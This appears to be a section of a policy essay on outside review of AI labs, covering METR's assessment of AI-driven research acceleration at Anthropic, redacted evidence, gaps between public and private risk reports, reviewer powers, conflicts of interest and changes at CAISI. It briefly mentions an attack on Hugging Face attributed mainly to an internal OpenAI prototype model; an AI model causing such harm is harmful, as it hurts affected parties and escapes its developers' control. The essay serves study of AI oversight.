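Anthropic gave METR much more time than OpenAI did. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Partway through, Anthropic gave six of them office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic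 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, a company may make progress faster than outsiders can check it. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the recent acceleration.

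Readers can check very little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, since helping competitors move faster could be dangerous, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead of them.

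METR's contract gave readers some protection. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The regulator that read Promontory's reports on Standard Chartered had no such protection.

Even so, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR acknowledged the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. When a company withholds the evidence, outsiders can judge a report only by who wrote it, so a review by technical specialists depends on the reviewer's reputation almost as much as one by a former secretary of state.

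### A disagreement with the company's own report

METR could compare two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa reported. The private version put its central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public version may have been accurate, but it sounded more certain than the private one that the figure was below two.

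In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone could not have known how close the company thought it was to that threshold. The review is among the best evidence in the AI industry that an outsider with private access can correct the impression a company gives the public.

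METR has also let readers see how its views changed after dealing with the company. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and decided that its evidence was inadequate. The report relied on a survey of how employees used the model, but the sample was small, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since. It then updated its review to reflect the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions of the review with an appendix on the differences.

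Publishing both versions takes almost no effort and makes it much harder for a company to soften a report unnoticed. A former official could ask for the right to do the same. This would not solve the problem of redacted evidence, but a company can keep information confidential without controlling the reviewer's conclusions. In an earlier project on the risks from AI agents inside four companies, METR let each company decide which of its non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but gave none of them editorial control.

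### Stopping a model and hearing from employees

The power to stop a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype it never meant to release. A reviewer therefore needs the power to intervene in training, testing and internal use. It is unclear whether the SSC's powers extend that far.

None of the outside evaluators appears to have the power to stop anything. They can warn the company and, within the limits of their contracts, the public. A former official who leads a review for the board is usually in the same position, unless the board agrees beforehand to pause a model when the reviewer asks.

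A reviewer also needs employees to speak honestly, which the researchers dismissed by OpenAI said their former colleagues were afraid to do. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids the largest AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not clearly protect staff who tell an outside reviewer. The reviewer's contract could protect those employees by allowing private interviews with anyone at the company and prohibiting retaliation. It could also bar the company's lawyers from coaching employees beforehand, as Boeing's lawyers reportedly did before staff spoke to the expert panel.

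### Evaluators with ties of their own

Good contract terms do not remove a reviewer's personal ties. Critics have accused evaluators at METR and elsewhere of being too close to the companies they examine. Curi reported that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit two weeks after the investigators' report came out. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

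A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. That is a reasonable defence, but the gap was short, and it isn't publicly known when OpenAI first approached him. Nothing suggests the marriage affected the report. METR says it discloses any conflict in its company assessments that it has been unable to resolve, but it sets that policy itself. No equivalent of section 208 requires private evaluators to step aside when a spouse has a financial interest in the company under review.

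AI companies and safety officials point out that the field has always been small and that people from the leading labs are well suited to evaluating models. The shortage is real, but hiring from the labs may put friends and former colleagues on both sides of a review. A former official from another field, such as a retired judge with no friends in AI, could decide which conflicts of interest are too serious and leave the testing to specialists.

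### Whether government service still signals independence

People who argue for appointing a former official assume that government service teaches people to put the public first, or at least gives them a career that didn't depend on the company. Recent reports about CAISI, which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), make that assumption less reliable.

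In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised a story in The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the office for science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

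A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the account ABC News published, critics feared that the administration might politicise the centre's decisions, or alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. All of these reports rely on unnamed sources, and a change in who supervises the centre does not prove that anyone has changed a finding.

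Outsiders would struggle to tell if someone had. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By contrast, the government's road-safety agency publishes its crash-test results, so carmakers and drivers can see them. The centre also has no permanent leader. The administration hired and then fired one director within days in April, and the replacement resigned a few months later.

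Someone who worked at the centre only after it stopped publishing its tests may have nothing to show except a job title when they later move to an AI company. The White House also wants AI companies to police themselves, so a serving official who answers to it cannot simply claim to be neutral between the companies and the public.

"Government experience" alone is now poor evidence of a reviewer's independence, although retired judges and former bank examiners are no less independent than before, since they built their careers elsewhere. Outsiders need to know which institution the reviewer worked for, who supervised them, and whether they ever published something that a company or their own superiors disliked.

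### How the current arrangements compare

Of the three main arrangements below, only OpenAI's committee can itself stop a release. The trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors have stronger protection against financial conflicts. The auditors that six companies have promised the White House could be stronger or weaker than either, since most of their terms are not public. In the table, "undisclosed" marks terms missing from the companies' announcements.

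| Term | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's trust, under its 2023 terms | Auditors under the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewers | The Foundation's board, most of whose members are also directors of the company | The existing trustees | The company |
| Who pays | The company must give the Foundation reasonable resources; members' pay undisclosed | Undisclosed | The company |
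| Tenure | Length of members' terms undisclosed | One-year terms | Undisclosed |
| Shares | The Foundation owns a large stake; members' own holdings undisclosed | Trustees have no financial stake | Undisclosed |
| Own staff | No public evidence of any | Undisclosed | The auditors' own employees |
| Access | The chair gets the same information as the company's directors; other terms undisclosed | Full extent undisclosed | Undisclosed |
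| Control of drafts and publication | Proceedings are confidential; any right to publish undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Power to stop a release | Yes | Only indirectly, by choosing directors | None announced |
| Protection for employees who speak to the reviewers | Regular contact with safety staff; specific protection undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
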